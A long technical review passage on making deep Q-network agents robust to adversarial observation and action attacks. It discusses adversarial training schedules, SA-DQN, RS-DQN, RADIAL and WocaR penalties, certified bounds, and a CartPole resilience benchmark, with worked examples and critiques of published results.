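The agent and the adversary keep separate replay buffers, and each treats the other's moves as part of how the environment behaves. This changes the Q-learning target. When the adversary moves next, the agent's target is

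y = r + γr_A + γ² max Q(s'',a'),

where r_A is the reward during the adversary's step and s'' is the state in which the agent regains control. The adversary's target works the same way with the signs reversed. It adds up the rewards from its own step and the agent's next ten, and discounts the value of its next turn by γ¹¹.

For example, suppose the agent's last step before the adversary's turn earns a reward of 0.4. The adversary then steers off course, earning a reward of 0.1, and returns control to the agent in a state worth 6. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.4 + 0.099 + 5.881 = 6.38. If the agent had kept control and reached a state worth 8, the target would have been 8.32. The frames don't show whose turn comes next, so the network has to average over the two cases.

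Unlike AGE, averaging in this way can make the agent cautious, because the harm from the adversary's move lowers the value of the agent's own preceding action. The same thing happened in the earlier route example when the buffer recorded the action the agent intended.

### Why the adversary starts late

When Pan and colleagues introduced the adversary too early, for example at the start of training, the agent couldn't earn any reward. If the car crashes whatever the agent does, every action has about the same Q-value target, so the agent can't learn which action is better.

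They therefore let the agent drive alone for the first 550,000 steps. Its exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 between steps 10,000 and 500,000, which left 50,000 steps for its learning to settle. The adversary then started with an untrained network and an empty buffer. It gained about 9,100 transitions per 100,000 steps, so its attacks presumably became harder to withstand only gradually.

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem with a different algorithm, PPO. Their driving agents learned more slowly when the adversary interfered too early, so each agent first trained alone for 200,000 steps. Neither study reports comparing several starting times, so the best delay remains unknown.

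### Results on the speedway

Pan and colleagues compared six DQN-based agents. They tested each one without interference, with a random action after every ten of its own, and with a trained adversary acting equally often. The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, which includes only penalties for being stuck or damaged. An average of −2.5 means one penalised step per episode.

| Agent | No interference | Random actions | Adversary |
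|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, trained with random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, trained with adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The full method reduced the penalty under attack from 4.0 to 0.1, or from 1.6 penalised steps per episode to one penalised step every 25 episodes. Some of the improvement came from the ten heads, which reduced the penalty to 2.5 without any interference in training. Training with random actions reduced it a little further, to 2.1, while training with an adversary reduced it to 1.0.

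When tested against the adversary, the agent trained with random actions did little better with the risk term, but the term reduced the penalty from 1.0 to 0.1 for the agent trained with an adversary. In that second comparison, both the agent and its adversary gain a risk term. Pan and colleagues didn't test a risk-averse agent trained with an ordinary adversary, or an ordinary agent trained with a risk-seeking one. The improvement may come mainly from the adversary searching harder for uncertain states.

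These are the most relevant results for a DQN, but Pan and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated training or how much the results varied. The table lists the "best" average reward, which may favour agents whose performance fluctuated. The tests also used the same ratio of ten steps to one as the training. The adversary forced actions without altering any frames, so the results don't show that the agents would recognise a perturbed observation.

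### What the adversary should aim for

Pan and colleagues object that an adversary that minimises total reward, as in the earlier robot work, may only make the agent slow or uncomfortable. This objection has led others to give the adversary a more specific aim.

Wang and colleagues replaced the learned adversary with a search for traffic situations in which the agent would break a safety rule against collisions and driving backwards. The search adjusted the starting position, speed and acceleration of the car in front. They then trained PPO agents in the situations it found. On 28,037 recorded motorway scenarios, a braking assistant collided in 4.59% of cases after ordinary training, 2.70% after training with a learned adversary and 0.015% after training with the search.

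They argue that the learned adversary did worse because it looked for low reward instead of danger. That can't explain the braking result, because low reward and danger were the same thing there: the braking agent lost reward only when it collided or drove backwards. A more likely explanation is that the learned adversary got no reward for a near miss, whereas the search received a graded measure of how close each attempt came to breaking the rule.

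*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a learned adversary but rewards it only for causing collisions. The adversary perturbs the driving agent's observations and learns to plan attacks over many steps. The driving agent, which was not a DQN and controlled continuous acceleration, succeeded at least 27.9% more often than agents trained with earlier methods. It also had limits on collision risk and on how far perturbations could change its actions, so the new adversary may explain only part of the improvement.

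### Easing off when the agent is already in danger

An agent may learn less if the adversary pushes harder after putting it in danger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, tested this on Walker-Run, where a simulated two-legged figure has to run. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains one actor and two critics.

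The experiment compared three adversaries, with five random seeds each. One attacked more strongly in high-risk states, one attacked more weakly there, and one ignored risk. The agent trained against the adversary that attacked more weakly in high-risk states earned the highest rewards and varied least between seeds. Stronger attacks in those states made training unstable and lowered the agent's final performance. A figure that has already lost its balance will probably fall whatever it does, so another push teaches the agent little about how to run.

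Their remedy changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R), where r is the agent's reward and R is a measure of physical risk. For the walker, R increases when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans away from upright or moves faster than 2. Training also adjusts the weight of each factor.

Suppose only height counts, with a weight of 1. A walker at the height limit earns 0.5, so the adversary earns −0.5. If the adversary knocks it down to 0.3 below the limit, the walker earns 0.2. An ordinary adversary would then earn −0.2, an improvement of 0.3. With the risk term, the adversary earns −(0.2 + 0.3) = −0.5 and gains nothing from the fall. The formula removes some of the incentive to keep the agent in a hopeless position, though it doesn't directly limit the force of an attack.

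Wu and colleagues' second change was to penalise disagreement between SAC's two critics. SAC uses the lower of their estimates in its target, so the target becomes too low if an adversary drives the estimates apart. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimates, divided by their typical size.

To test the finished agents, they froze each one and trained a new adversary against it. The table compares their method with the best other adversarial method on each task. Standard deviations over five seeds are in brackets.

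| Task | Risk-sensitive method | Best other adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 299.9 (46.7) | 257.7 (50.3) |
| Hopper-Stand | 190.1 (190.7) | 153.4 (111.5) |
| Cheetah-Run | 310.1 (27.0) | 292.9 (42.0) |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 (0.3) | 498.3 (0.6) |

The new method had the highest average on all four tasks, but the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. On Hopper-Stand, its standard deviation was as large as its average. Wu and colleagues also report better results when they tested the agents with changed masses, friction and damping. Removing either the risk term or the penalty on disagreement lowered performance.

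The penalty probably had little effect at the weight Wu and colleagues chose, 0.0001. If the critics estimate 10 and 6 and the correct target is 8, then under the published formula the ordinary loss pulls each critic towards the target about 160,000 times as strongly as the penalty does. The scores also rose and fell irregularly as they varied the weight. The evidence for easing off in high-risk states is more convincing, though the direct comparison covers only one task.

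This finding seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' method, which rewards the adversary for seeking risk, but the two studies measure risk differently. When a car is certain to crash, all ten heads should eventually predict similarly low values, so the adversary gets no variance bonus for that state. The bonus is largest where the outcome is still uncertain, which is where an agent may have the most to learn. Wu and colleagues' measure, by contrast, keeps increasing as the walker falls. The driving adversary also controlled only one step in eleven, which gave the agent time to recover between attacks.

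Other work on continuous control also limits the adversary. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) rewards it for the ratio of the agent's cost to the squared size of the disturbance, so doubling a force raises the reward only if the cost more than quadruples. The agents use DDPG, another actor-critic method. On a double pendulum, they had the lowest cost at every force tested, but the advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of attacks in each state so that the task remains solvable. An adversary that chooses whole actions for a DQN has no force to reduce, but a programmer could let it act less often in dangerous states.

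### Starting in a perturbed environment

A programmer using a simulator can also start an episode with the agent already in a difficult situation. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. An adversary makes up to three changes to the kitchen before play begins, such as leaving an onion or a dish on a counter. These changes alter the true state, so the agent sees the kitchen correctly but may not know how to act in it.

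The adversary chooses the changes using recorded games and the gradient of the agent's policy. It estimates how much each change would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions, excludes changes that often occur in normal play, and combines the most harmful ones. The agents use PPO. In some kitchens, their scores dropped almost to zero.

An agent that scores nothing has the same problem as Pan and colleagues' agent when it met its adversary too early. Wang and Liu's solution, Boosted Adversarial Training, has two stages:

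1. Supervised learning trains the agent to act in the perturbed kitchen much as it would in the original one. The training examples come from 20 recorded games of 800 steps each. The agent doesn't have to copy its old behaviour exactly, so it can still learn to respond to the changes.
2. Reinforcement learning continues for 8 million steps, with episodes that start from the original kitchen, kitchens chosen by the adversary and randomly changed kitchens.

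The table gives average scores over the six kitchen layouts for agents in which one network controls both cooks.

| Training | No changes | Random changes | Adversary's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, a loss designed for small observation attacks | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

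Boosted Adversarial Training did best on average, including in unchanged kitchens, but it didn't always beat training with varied starting kitchens. Under attack, it scored 248 to the other method's 114 in one layout, but 197 to 221 in another. Most of the improvement over ordinary training may therefore come from experiencing a range of kitchens. The comparison doesn't include an agent that skipped the first, supervised stage and went through only the second, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

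Wang and Liu write that the method could extend to value-based algorithms, but their experiments cover only PPO. A DQN version might first train the Q-values for a perturbed kitchen towards those for the original kitchen, then let ordinary Q-learning correct them.

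## Adding a robustness term to the Q-learning loss

A network can also learn to resist false observations without any change in the agent's experience. The agent explores and fills its replay buffer as usual, but the loss includes a penalty that grows when a small change to an observation could alter the agent's choice. In the earlier CartPole example, three sets of weights gave the agent the same preference in every training state, but the smallest perturbation that reversed it ranged from 0.010 to 0.048. The ordinary Q-learning loss doesn't favour any of these networks over the others, while the penalty favours those whose preference takes a larger perturbation to reverse.

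### A decision process with false observations

Zhang and colleagues derive their penalty from a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. An SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent in each state s. If the perturbation size is b, B(s) contains every observation in which each input is within b of its true value. The adversary picks s̃ from B(s) and the agent acts on s̃, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s.

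Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses each perturbation from the current state alone, by a rule that never changes. This suits an attack on a finished agent with frozen weights, but not an adversary limited to, say, 20 perturbations per episode, which has to track how many it has used. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, which follows fixed probabilities, the adversary can fit its choice to the agent's policy.

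If the policy is fixed, its value under the strongest possible attack obeys a Bellman equation. For a DQN, which takes one action per observation, the equation is

V(s) = min [r + γV(s')],

averaged over the possible next states. The minimum runs over the actions that the adversary can provoke by showing something in B(s). Repeated updates with this equation converge on the right values, as they do in ordinary Q-learning.

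Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, and there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay or move on. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1, and 1 for staying in state 2 or state 3. The adversary can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
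|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move at random, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay no matter which state it observes, but then it earns nothing from state 1, so no policy is best in every state. Choosing at random also beats every deterministic policy from state 1, which is a problem for DQNs because they act deterministically once trained. However, the example depends on an unusually powerful adversary.

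As *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* points out, the 2020 work gave no explicit algorithm for solving an SA-MDP. Zhang and colleagues instead prove a limit on the damage. The value that a policy loses to the strongest adversary is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities),

where the last factor is the most that any allowed perturbation can shift the policy's choice in any state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping this shift small therefore limits the loss.

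The result is of limited use for a DQN, whose action either stays the same or changes completely, so the last factor is 0 or 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is either 0 or 19,802. Discounted returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no agent could lose more than 200. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for an agent whose action changes in a few states, and an agent whose action never changes obviously loses nothing. The theorem gives a reason to penalise changes of action but doesn't show that halving their number would halve the damage.

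### The SA-DQN penalty

SA-DQN, the version of the method for deep Q-networks, adds this penalty for each state s in a training batch:

max{ max [Q(s̃,a) − Q(s̃,a*)], −c }.

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the true state s. The inner maximum is taken over every observation s̃ in B(s) and every action a other than a*, and it measures how far the adversary can put another action ahead of a*. If it is positive, the adversary can change the agent's choice. If it is negative, a* keeps a lead. Once that lead reaches the small positive constant c, increasing it further does not reduce the penalty.

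The CartPole agent from earlier prefers pushing right by 0.36, and the weights behind this preference are 1, 2, 6 and 3. An adversary can shift the preference by b times the sum of the weights, or 12b. With c = 0.1, the penalty depends on b as follows:

| b | Largest lead for pushing left | Penalty | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.24 | −0.10 | Nothing, since the lead for pushing right exceeds c |
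| 0.025 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Widens the lead, though the choice is already safe |
| 0.050 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Reduces the adversary's lead |

At b = 0.05, a gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone changes the weights to 0.97, 1.85, 5.98 and 3.07, and the penalty drops from 0.24 to 0.21. Only the fourth weight rises. The fourth input is 0.12, so it still favours pushing right after the adversary lowers it by 0.05. The first and third inputs also favour pushing right, but the adversary can reverse them, and the second already favours pushing left. The penalty thus makes the network rely more on evidence that is larger than the perturbation.

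The penalty also differs between the three networks that ordinary training does not distinguish. At b = 0.05, it is 0.015 for the network that was hardest to fool, 0.24 for the middle one, and 1.39 for the easiest to fool.

The full loss is the TD-error loss plus the penalty times a weight, averaged over the batch. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They trained without the penalty for 1.5 million steps, raised b gradually from 0 over the next 4 million, and held it at its full value for the last 500,000. The buffer stores true transitions throughout, and the perturbed observations are used only to calculate the loss.

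### Finding the worst observation

Computing the penalty requires finding the worst observation in B(s), but for an Atari screen, B(s) contains far too many observations to try them all. Zhang and colleagues approximate the penalty in two ways.

One method uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step several times with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping every input within b of its true value. PGD finds a bad observation but may miss a worse one, so the penalty can be too low.

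The other method calculates bounds on the Q-values. Starting from the range of each input, the program works out the range of every unit in the next layer, and so on up to the Q-values. Zhang and colleagues call this a convex relaxation. The true worst case always lies within the bounds, so this penalty is never too low, but it can be much too high. Suppose two units both equal an input x, which can move by b in either direction, and the network subtracts one unit from the other. The result is always 0, but if the program tracks the two ranges separately, it calculates that the result can move by 2b in either direction. This overestimation builds up from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues found the simplest bounds too inaccurate for stable training and used a tighter version that is slower to compute.

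Bounds have the advantage of giving a certificate. If no other action can have a higher Q-value than a*, even at the limits of the bounds, no perturbation within b can change the choice, regardless of the adversary's method or target action.

An agent can also use bounds after training. CARRL, a method described in a review by Li and colleagues, picks the action whose lowest possible Q-value is highest. It would choose an action worth 9.9 with a range of 9.4 to 10.4 over one worth 10 with a range of 7 to 13. CARRL needs no special training, but the ranges for an ordinary network may be too wide to be informative.

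### Scores on Atari

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of agent against the same untargeted ten-step PGD attack at b = 1/255 and averaged each score over 50 episodes.

| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 1,308.4 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial training, half of frames attacked | 10.1 | −21.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 1,126.0 | 9.4 |
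| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 1,245.2 | 1,006.0 |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1,235.4 | 1,232.4 |

Adversarial training lowered the clean score in all three games and did not improve the score under attack. On BankHeist, it did worse than no defence. The same happened in a fourth game, RoadRunner, where the adversarially trained agent scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 under attack. SA-DQN with bounds scored 44,638 without an attack and 44,732 under attack.

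The gap between SA-DQN and the other agents is too large to be noise. The table is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the baseline may never have trained on a perturbed frame. Zhang and colleagues repeated their PPO training at least 15 times and their DDPG training 11 times, but they report no comparable spread across training runs for the Atari agents.

SA-DQN with bounds had a certificate for every action on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. SA-DQN with PGD had no certificates on any game, although it won every point on Pong under attack. A missing certificate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is vulnerable. The bounds may just be loose, as they tend to be for a network trained without them.

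Certificates for individual actions certify an episode's reward only if they cover every step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 98.4% coverage leaves 16 steps uncertified. If the adversary could provoke either of two actions at each of these steps, there are up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 action sequences to check. (Zhang and colleagues give the general count as nᵐ for n uncertified steps with m possible actions each, but it should be mⁿ.) Even full coverage applies only to the episodes tested, since another starting position could lead to an uncertified state.

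### A student that explores

The SA-DQN penalty acts directly on the Q-values, which are supposed to predict reward. If two actions are equally good, their Q-values should be equal, but the penalty pushes them apart whenever the gap is smaller than c. The distortion can be small. With a penalty weight of 0.01 and an agent that tries both actions equally often, the estimates would settle about 0.04 apart. A heavier penalty would distort them more.

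Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) had already found a way around this conflict in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RS-DQN, uses two networks with the same architecture. The Q-network learns from the replay buffer with the ordinary loss. The student network learns to choose the same actions as the Q-network, and it plays the game both during training and afterwards. Only the student receives robustness training.

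Because Q-learning is off-policy, the Q-network can learn correct values from the student's transitions, provided that the student explores enough.

For each state s in a batch, the program does the following:

1. It finds the action a* that the Q-network prefers in the true state s.
2. It uses PGD against the student to find a perturbed observation s̃ that makes a* less likely.
3. It updates the student to raise the softmax probability of a* at s̃.

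Suppose the student's scores at s̃ are 10.12 for pushing left and 9.88 for pushing right, and the Q-network scores right higher. The student's probability for right is 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If training raised the student's score for right until it led by 5, the loss would drop to 0.007. A lead that large in a Q-network would overstate the difference in future reward, but it does no harm in the student, whose scores only have to rank the actions correctly.

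Fischer and colleagues trained for 4 million frames and attacked with a four-step PGD at b = 0.004. On Road Runner, the attack reduced an ordinary DQN's score from 9,407 to 0 and RS-DQN's from 11,920 to 9,293. On Freeway, the ordinary DQN's score fell from 33.0 to 0, while RS-DQN's fell only from 29.3 to 27.9. These scores aren't directly comparable with SA-DQN's, because the attack was weaker and the training shorter. Fischer and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored 222 on Bank Heist, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 1,308.

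Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods, but the RS-DQN scores they quote come from a separate experiment in which an adversary also interfered with training. It perturbed frames to reinforce the action the agent already preferred, so that training seemed to go well. Under attack, the RS-DQN agent from that experiment scored 5,753 on Road Runner, compared with 9,293 for the agent trained without interference.

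The same experiment offers some support for plain adversarial training. In all five games, ordinary DQNs trained under this interference did better against the test attack than those trained without it. Their score under attack was 22.5 instead of 0 on Freeway, and 1,267 instead of 0 on Road Runner. These results are modest next to RS-DQN's, but they are evidence against the claim that exposure to perturbed frames does nothing for a DQN.

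Fischer and colleagues also trained students with bounds instead of PGD. The largest perturbation that provably left a student's choice of action unchanged averaged between 1.1 and 2.0 steps of 8-bit brightness, depending on the game, against practically zero for an ordinary DQN. But an average above 1 doesn't guarantee that the choice withstands a one-step change in every frame. Training with bounds also lowered the clean score on Pong, which was 5.1 instead of 20.2.

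### Weighting mistakes by their cost

SA-DQN treats every change of action alike. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL-DQN, which penalises a possible change according to how much value it would lose.

The method uses bounds to find the lowest and highest value that each action's estimate could take under a perturbation of size b. Let a be the action the agent took and y another action. RADIAL computes

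G = max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,y)),

the loss from taking y instead of a, and

O = max(0, highest Q for y − lowest Q for a + G/2),

the overlap between the two ranges plus a safety margin of half the loss. The penalty is the sum of G × O over all the other actions. RADIAL minimises a weighted average of this penalty and the ordinary loss.

Take the three actions from an earlier example, with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, and suppose a perturbation can move each estimate by 3 in either direction. If the agent took the best action, the penalties are:

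| Other action | G | Overlap without margin | O | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 9.9 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.95 | 0.6 |
| Worth 2 | 8 | −2 | 2 | 16 |

The adversary can easily make the agent choose the action worth 9.9, but this loses almost no value, so the action adds little to RADIAL's loss. The adversary can't make the agent choose the action worth 2, yet that action accounts for most of the loss because the safety margin is too small for a mistake that would lose so much value. With the same bounds, the SA-DQN penalty would be 5.9 and would come entirely from the action worth 9.9.

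During each update, RADIAL treats G as a constant. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by giving every action the same value, which would make it useless for choosing actions.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the highest value the ordinary loss could reach under attack, but the overlap version worked better for DQN. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), which builds a training curriculum on RADIAL, uses the overlap version for the same reason. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their agents outperformed SA-DQN and RS-DQN under attacks of varying strength and handled perturbations up to five times as large.

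RADIAL uses the simple kind of bounds that Zhang and colleagues rejected as too inaccurate, so the gain can't come from tighter bounds. In RADIAL's architecture, each Q-value is the sum of a value for the state and an advantage for the action. The state's value is the same for all actions and can't affect their order, so RADIAL computes bounds only for the advantages, which may help to make the simple bounds usable.

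### Estimating the worst-case value

Even RADIAL measures how bad a mistake is with Q-values that assume good play and accurate observations from the next step onwards. When an adversary attacks at every step, a mistake that lowers the Q-value only slightly can lead to disaster, as it did for the car that steered towards the wall.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, address this with a second set of values. Their method, WocaR, trains an extra network to estimate W(s,a), the reward that the agent would still collect after action a if the adversary attacked as harmfully as possible from then on. The target is

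r + γ min W(s',a'),

where the minimum runs over the actions that an adversary limited to b could provoke in s'. This is the Bellman equation for the strongest adversary, turned into a learning rule. The program uses bounds to list the actions that the adversary could provoke. Loose bounds make the list too long, and the estimate of W then errs on the low side. The extra network learns from ordinary transitions, so nobody has to attack the agent or train an adversary.

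Klima and colleagues used a similar target, but theirs gave the worst action in the next state a fixed weight. WocaR counts a bad action only if a perturbation within b could make the network choose it. At the junction from the earlier example, going straight earns 10 and swerving earns −50, while the other route always earns 8. If some perturbation within b makes the agent swerve, the worst-case value of the junction is −50. Otherwise it is 10, and the agent has no reason to avoid the junction.

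WocaR then steers the agent towards actions with high ordinary and worst-case values. If the worst-case value had a weight of 0.1, a vulnerable junction would again be worth 4, and the agent would take the other route. It could return to the junction once training had made its choice there secure.

WocaR also penalizes changes of action, with a larger weight in states where the choice of action matters most for future reward. This addresses Behzadan and Hsu's criticism of blanket perturbation more directly than AGE does.

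Liang and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods on many Atari games and simulated robots. One of the robots, a two-legged walker controlled by a PPO agent rather than a DQN, learned to lower its body, which presumably makes a fall less likely. This behaviour suggests that the worst-case values affect more than just the network's sensitivity. A walker trained against a learned adversary hopped on one leg instead.

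### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent research has moved from single choices towards the reward of a whole episode. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) distinguish a network's sensitivity to small changes from dangers in the task itself. In their example, a traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge is the better choice even for a traveller with steady judgement.

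They conclude that the penalties of 2020 weren't robust enough against stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues' own results support this for continuous control, where the score of a PPO agent with the penalty fell from 3,704 to 1,224 on Hopper under their strongest attack. The criticism applies less to a DQN with a certificate for every action, because no attack of the same size can change its actions. It could apply to RoadRunner, where more than half of the actions had no certificate.

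Nakanishi and colleagues' remedy is to use one network for both the adversary's values and the agent's worst-case values. This works because the agent gains exactly what the adversary loses, so the two sets of values differ only in sign. They developed the method for actor-critic agents and credit WocaR with having already shown good results for DQN.

Li and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed minimum reward over a whole episode for agents that act on Q-values, which the certificates for single actions couldn't provide. The agent averages its Q-values over random noise added to the observation, which limits how much a small perturbation can change its behaviour. The adversary's budget limits the total size of its perturbations over the episode, so its strength isn't directly comparable with b.

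To raise the guaranteed minimum, Li and colleagues make the agent averse to risk. In place of the average return, it maximises

(1/β) ln E[exp(βG)],

where G is the discounted return, E is the average over possible outcomes and β is negative. For an action that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, the average is 5. At β = −0.1 the formula gives 3.8, so the agent would prefer a certain 4. At β = −1 it gives 0.7, so the agent would prefer a certain 1.

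Risk-averse training generally produced higher guarantees than ordinary training, especially against larger perturbations. As risk aversion increased, the guarantees rose and then fell, because the agents became too conservative. For example, an agent that chooses a certain reward of 1 over an average reward of 5 has little reward to lose to an adversary.

### Recovery, and a possible combination with AGE

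A penalty on changes of action protects the agent's choice when its observation is false, but it doesn't prepare the agent for the state it reaches after a bad choice. SA-DQN, RS-DQN and RADIAL reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas practice at recovery reduces the damage from each one. By the figures in the earlier CartPole example, one successful attack on an agent that can't recover does as much damage as 16 on an agent that can.

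If no attack succeeds, as in SA-DQN's test episodes on Pong and Freeway, the agent has nothing to recover from. Recovery matters if the adversary uses a larger perturbation than in training, or if many actions lack certificates.

The penalty also applies only to states in the replay buffer. After a successful attack, the agent may reach a state it rarely met in training, where training has not made its choices robust. AGE could help, since its harmful actions would put more of these states into the buffer. It would also provide data on bad actions for WocaR's extra network, as it would for Klima and colleagues' target.

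Combining a robustness term with adversarially guided exploration appears to be untested. Zhang and colleagues explored with ordinary ε-greedy. Fischer and colleagues came closest to adapting exploration to the defence. They gave the student noisy weights and quadrupled the noise while it explored, reasoning that the student lags behind the Q-network and may need more varied experience. However, this noise doesn't favour harmful actions.

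SA-DQN's penalty would work with AGE as it is, because it always protects the action with the highest Q-value. RADIAL's formula would need a change because it protects the action that the agent took. When AGE takes the worst action in a state, no other action has a lower Q-value, so G is 0 for all of them. The penalty then vanishes, and the transition would contribute nothing to robustness there. Using the best action in the formula instead of the action taken would solve the problem.

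## Testing whether training has made the agent robust

An agent's score under attack depends on both how easily false observations change its actions and how badly it plays after a wrong action. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) designed a test that isolates the second factor. They assume that the adversary can always make the agent take the action the adversary chooses, and measure how much damage these forced actions do. They also used the test to evaluate AGE.

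### How the benchmark works

The adversary is a second DQN. It plays against a finished agent, whose weights no longer change. Each step has four parts:

1. The adversary observes the true state and the action that the agent is about to take.
2. It either leaves that action alone or forces the worst action, which it finds from the agent's own Q-values.
3. It receives 0 for leaving the action alone and −1 for forcing one.
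4. If the episode ends, it also receives the highest possible score minus the agent's score.

For example, if the pole in CartPole falls after 20 steps and the adversary forced the agent's action in six of them, the adversary collects 480 − 6 = 474. It therefore collects more by ending the episode sooner and forcing fewer actions.

Once the adversary has stopped improving, it plays more episodes against the same agent. Behzadan and Hsu define resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the maximum regret, and they measure it by the average number of forced actions per episode. A higher average means the agent is more resilient. To measure robustness, they limit the number of perturbations and record the largest regret that the adversary can cause, so a lower regret means the agent is more robust.

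Behzadan and Hsu tested a DQN, an A2C agent and a PPO2 agent on CartPole. A2C is an actor-critic method closely related to A3C, and PPO2 is a version of PPO. Neither produces Q-values, so they calculated r + γV(s') for each action, where V(s') is the agent's estimate of the next state's value. In the table, the number of steps survived is 500 minus the regret.

| Agent | Average regret | Steps survived | Forced actions | Share of steps forced |
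|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 491.15 | 8.85 | 6.95 | 79% |
| PPO2 | 490.47 | 9.53 | 7.72 | 81% |
| A2C | 488.16 | 11.84 | 8.71 | 74% |

Behzadan and Hsu conclude that the DQN was the least resilient and the A2C agent the most.

### Why an unlimited adversary separates agents poorly

The DQN lasted about nine steps, and the adversary controlled seven of them. In CartPole's standard physics, nine pushes in the same direction are enough to tilt an upright pole past 12 degrees, and a pole that starts with a slight lean can fall after eight. An adversary with that much control would defeat a perfect agent almost as quickly. The maximum regret was 492 for all three agents, which corresponds to an eight-step episode.

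The differences in the number of forced actions are also small compared with the variation in the test. Against the A2C agent, the adversary averaged 7.69 forced actions at the end of its training and 8.71 in the final test, although neither the agent nor the method had changed. That change of 1.02 exceeds the gap of 0.77 between the DQN and PPO2 in the final test. The adversary forced more actions in the final test but achieved less, with regret falling from 491.44 to 488.16. The A2C agent's first place may partly reflect a poorly trained adversary.

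Another problem is the adversary's discount factor of 0.99. The adversary receives nearly all its reward when the episode ends, so each step of delay reduces that reward of nearly 500 by about 1%. Ending an episode on step 8 instead of step 9 raises the adversary's return by about 5.5, enough to outweigh the penalty for five extra forced actions. The adversary also gets a higher return from forcing seven actions and finishing in eight steps than from forcing four and finishing in twelve, although either attack ruins the episode. The reported count is therefore not the fewest forced actions that could defeat the agent.

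Behzadan and Hsu call their result a loose lower bound on resilience, but it can also be an overestimate. Real observation attacks sometimes fail, so they would need more attempts than the benchmark counts, which makes the result too low. But an adversary that has not found the best strategy forces more actions than necessary, which makes the agent look more resilient than it is.

They also found that the adversaries attacked mostly in the first few steps of an episode. They take this as evidence against an assumption they attribute to *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that attacks do the most damage near the end. But when an episode lasts only nine steps, its first few steps are also near the end.

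### Limiting the adversary to five actions

The agents differ much more when the adversary has a limited budget. A budget of ten forced actions made little difference, because about 7.5 were enough for maximum regret. With five, the results were:

| Agent | Regret with five forced actions | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 462.5 | 37.5 |
| PPO2 | 268.2 | 231.8 |
| A2C | 224 | 276 |

The ranking is the same as before, but the DQN and A2C agents are now 238.5 points apart, compared with 3 in the unlimited test. With only five forced actions, an agent that can recover has time to do so.

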